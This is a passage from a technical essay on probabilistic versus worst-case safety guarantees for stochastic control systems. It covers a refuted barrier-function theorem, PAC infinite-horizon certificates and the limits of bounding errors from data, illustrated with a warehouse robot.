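Gao and colleagues motivate probabilistic sets partly by their ability to handle unbounded disturbances, which robust sets cannot handle. In a bounded region, this advantage holds only over a finite time. For an unstable two-dimensional system with untruncated normal noise, they compute sets in which the state can stay for five steps with 80% probability. For the infinite horizon, they truncate the noise at 0.05, which is 1.5 standard deviations. The region with an 80% chance of lasting safety is then larger than the robust core, but the core exists only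 because the noise is truncated.

In the usual control-theory sense, a robust core must keep the state inside it under every possible disturbance, whereas an absorbing set need only do so with probability one. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026; PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") shows that this difference disappears under mild conditions: the next state is a continuous function of the state and the disturbance, and the disturbances are independent draws from a distribution with full support, meaning that every neighbourhood of every allowed disturbance has positive probability.

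If some allowed disturbance could push the state out of a closed absorbing set, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would too. Together these disturbances have positive probability, which contradicts the definition of an absorbing set. So a compact safe set offers a positive chance of lasting safety if and only if it contains a set that is invariant under every allowed disturbance. This is the worst-case condition, and it depends only on the dynamics and the limits of the disturbance, not on the probabilities within those limits.

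### A refuted claim in continuous time

For a time, the literature on continuous-time systems contained a much more optimistic result. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) considered systems driven by Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk with normal steps. It extended the barrier condition to these systems by requiring the average rate of change of h to be at least −h at every moment. Its Theorem 3 stated that a system meeting this condition stays in the safe set for all time with probability one.

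*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a simple example. Let the state be a Brownian motion with no control, and let h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds. But a Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of going below zero within one unit of time, and it is certain to do so eventually.

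Without noise, the condition works because h can't cross zero if its rate of change there is at least zero. With noise, the average change in h is proportional to the elapsed time, while the typical random change is proportional to the square root of that time. Over very short times the random change is much larger, so a limit on the average rate can't keep the state from crossing the boundary.

The error in the proof was in an induction over time. The proof divided time at the moments when h crosses a fixed level, alternately upwards and downwards, and established the result on each interval in turn. But a Brownian path that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often immediately afterwards. All the crossing times therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment. So and colleagues cite five later papers that had relied on the guarantee.

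### What survives of the claim

Clark's paper also contained a version for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow without limit as the state approaches the boundary. So and colleagues could neither complete the original proof of this version nor find a counterexample, so they proved the result by a different method, which does not divide time at the crossings. They also derived a corrected condition on h, using 1/h as the reciprocal function, which requires the average rate of change of h near the boundary to be at least about v/h, where v is the variance that the noise adds to h per unit of time.

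This requirement is severe close to the wall. In the running example, where the variance is about 1.85 cm² per second, the robot must retreat at 1.85 cm per second when it is 1 cm from the wall, 18.5 cm per second at 1 mm, and 18.5 metres per second at a hundredth of a millimetre.

Even an unlimited force keeps the state from reaching the wall only if it grows fast enough near the wall. So and colleagues consider a retreat speed of k v/h^p. If p is less than 1, the state reaches the wall with positive probability, even though the speed becomes infinite there. If p is 1, the state never reaches the wall if k is at least 1/2. If p is greater than 1, any positive k is enough.

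No real actuator meets these conditions. A robot with normally distributed errors, running at ten steps a second, has a nonzero chance of leaving the safe set in any single step, however far it is from the boundary and whatever its filter does.

### One error bound for every state

A guarantee for unlimited operation is possible when the risk is taken only once. Suppose that, with probability 99.5% over the collection of the data, an error bound holds at all states and inputs simultaneously. If it holds, the worst-case induction applies and the robot never leaves the safe set, so the probability of lasting safety is at least 99.5%. The 0.5% risk that the bound is wrong comes entirely from the data collected in the laboratory and does not grow with the number of steps or missions.

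The grid of test points described earlier can supply such a bound. Suppose the robot's shortfall depends only on its distance from the wall, with no fresh noise at each step, and changes by at most 1 mm for each centimetre of distance. The engineers measure it at 51 points, every 2 cm from the wall out to 1 m. Every distance in this range is within 1 cm of a measured point, so the shortfall is never more than the largest measured value plus 1 mm. If each measurement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.51% by the union bound. This limit depends on the number of test points rather than the number of steps, so it is the same whether the mission lasts ten minutes or ten years.

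The method assumes a limit on how fast the shortfall can change, and this limit cannot be confirmed from the measurements. For learned models with many variables, engineers can use regression methods that give an error band around the fitted function, but these bands require a similar assumption about how smooth the true dynamics are. The error must also be a fixed function. If the floor wears down over the years, the measurements no longer describe it. If part of the error is new noise at every step, that part still needs its own upper limit.

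### Known limits on the noise

For systems with fresh noise, the method of Wu and colleagues gives a guarantee for unlimited operation from a finite sample. It assumes that the dynamics, including the controller, are known exactly and that the disturbance always lies in a known bounded set. The disturbance's distribution may be unknown, but it must have full support on that set, and the draws must be independent.

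They first compute a robust core from the dynamics and the limits alone. They then look for a second function, w, that is at most zero outside the safe set and grows by a fixed factor c > 1 at every step until the state reaches the core. Because w has a largest value H in the region outside the core, it can keep growing there for only a limited number of steps. A system that starts with w = w₀ must reach the core within

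K = ⌊log_c(H/w₀)⌋ + 1

steps, provided that the growth condition holds each time. If it holds with probability at least 1 − α at each step, the probability of lasting safety is at least (1 − α)^K. This has the form of the product bound, but K is the number of steps needed to reach the core, which does not depend on how long the system runs.

The value of α comes from the sample of disturbances. Wu and colleagues require the growth condition to hold for every sampled disturbance at every state outside the core, which a computer can check because the dynamics are known. Scenario theory, a statistical method, then limits the chance that a new disturbance will break the condition at any of those states. The resulting rate holds for each state separately, as a per-step rate strictly should. A conformal margin does not provide this. The method needs about (2/α)(ln(1/β) + m) samples, where β is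 the permitted chance that the sample misleads and m is the number of adjustable coefficients. With α = 3%, 99.9% confidence and a full polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, that is about 1,500 samples.

Their first test system shows how restrictive worst-case analysis can be. The state is a point in a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies its position by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where r is its distance from the centre and d is a disturbance between −1 and 1. If d can equal 1 at every step, the state is sure to stay in the disc only if it starts with r² at most 0.1, so the robust core fills 10% of the disc. But the disturbance in the experiment is concentrated around zero with a standard deviation of 0.07, which puts the worst case about 14 standard deviations away.

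With α = 3%, the method certified 87% of the disc. The certified probability falls with the number of steps a state takes to reach the core, from 97% for one step to 86% for five and 63% for fifteen. For a start at r = 0.45, the guarantee is 94% for unlimited time. The guarantee from an earlier method for missions of limited length drops below 5% after 100 steps.

The 94% bound is still very loose, because from r = 0.45 the state moves outwards only if d exceeds 0.83, which is nearly 12 standard deviations. The sample size limits the guarantee, and lowering α to one in a million would take about 46 million samples.

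Across nine simulated systems with up to six state variables, the region with a certified probability of at least 80% was always larger than the region that worst-case methods could certify. In the six-dimensional system it was 19% of the safe set, compared with 6.5%. In a second detailed example, a model of two interacting species, the robust core covered about 66% of the safe set and the full method certified 94%. In simulations of that model, the growth condition held on more than 99.6% of steps, above the 97% the theory required. Replacing the core with one covering 12% reduced the certified region only to 89%. All nine systems had known polynomial equations, so the experiments did not test learned models. With a learned model, one could not compute a sampled disturbance's effect at states other than the one where it occurred.

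### Why data alone cannot supply the limit

Wu and colleagues assume that the limits of the disturbance are known. No statistical procedure can replace this assumption with a finite set of recorded errors.

No procedure can reliably bound the largest possible shortfall of every robot from a recording alone. Suppose a procedure estimates this maximum from 10,000 recorded shortfalls. For a given robot, there is some level L that the estimate exceeds at most 1% of the time. Now consider a second robot with the same errors, except that each step has a one in a million chance of a shortfall larger than L. In 99% of cases, a 10,000-step recording from the second robot contains no such shortfall and looks exactly like one from the first. The procedure therefore returns at most L for the second robot at least 98% of the time, which is too low, because a shortfall above L occurs about once in 28 hours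 of driving. The same argument works for a recording of any length, with a correspondingly rarer shortfall.

This is the construction Tkachev and Abate use to eliminate lasting safety, applied to the data. To get a finite limit that holds for all time, engineers have to add something the recording doesn't contain, such as the physical and smoothness limits described earlier.

### Worst-case or probabilistic design

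Besides the conservatism of worst-case bounds, discussed earlier, Cosner and colleagues give two arguments for probabilistic design. First, a probabilistic guarantee weakens gradually as conditions get worse. Second, an infinite-horizon criterion is too coarse, because it assigns zero probability of lasting safety both to a robot that leaves the safe set after ten seconds and to one that would take 10^15 years. An operator wants to know the exit rate, and a robot's service life is finite.

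Even a finite service life can require a very small exit probability per step. A robot that works eight hours a day for ten years takes about a billion steps, so a lifetime risk of 1% allows an exit probability of about 10^−11 per step. Like the aircraft targets, this is too small to verify by testing. Any claim at this level has to assume a shape for the tail of the errors, and in the running example the choice of tail made the difference between 10^15 years and three hours.

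Worst-case design also relies on an assumption that data cannot confirm, but a weaker one. It assumes that the errors stay within a limit, whatever their distribution or dependence. If that limit is slightly too small, the filter misses occasionally. The drawback, as described earlier, is that a large margin takes up space.

The method of Wu and colleagues uses probabilistic error limits until the system reaches the core and worst-case limits after that. For a warehouse robot, the core might be a charging dock, where the robot stands still and its model error cannot move it. The robot can stay safe there indefinitely, but it has to leave to work. If each trip carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the robot has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trips safely, or about 208 shifts at 48 trips a shift. To avoid this growing risk while it works, the robot needs a core that covers its whole working area,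 with an error limit that holds throughout it.
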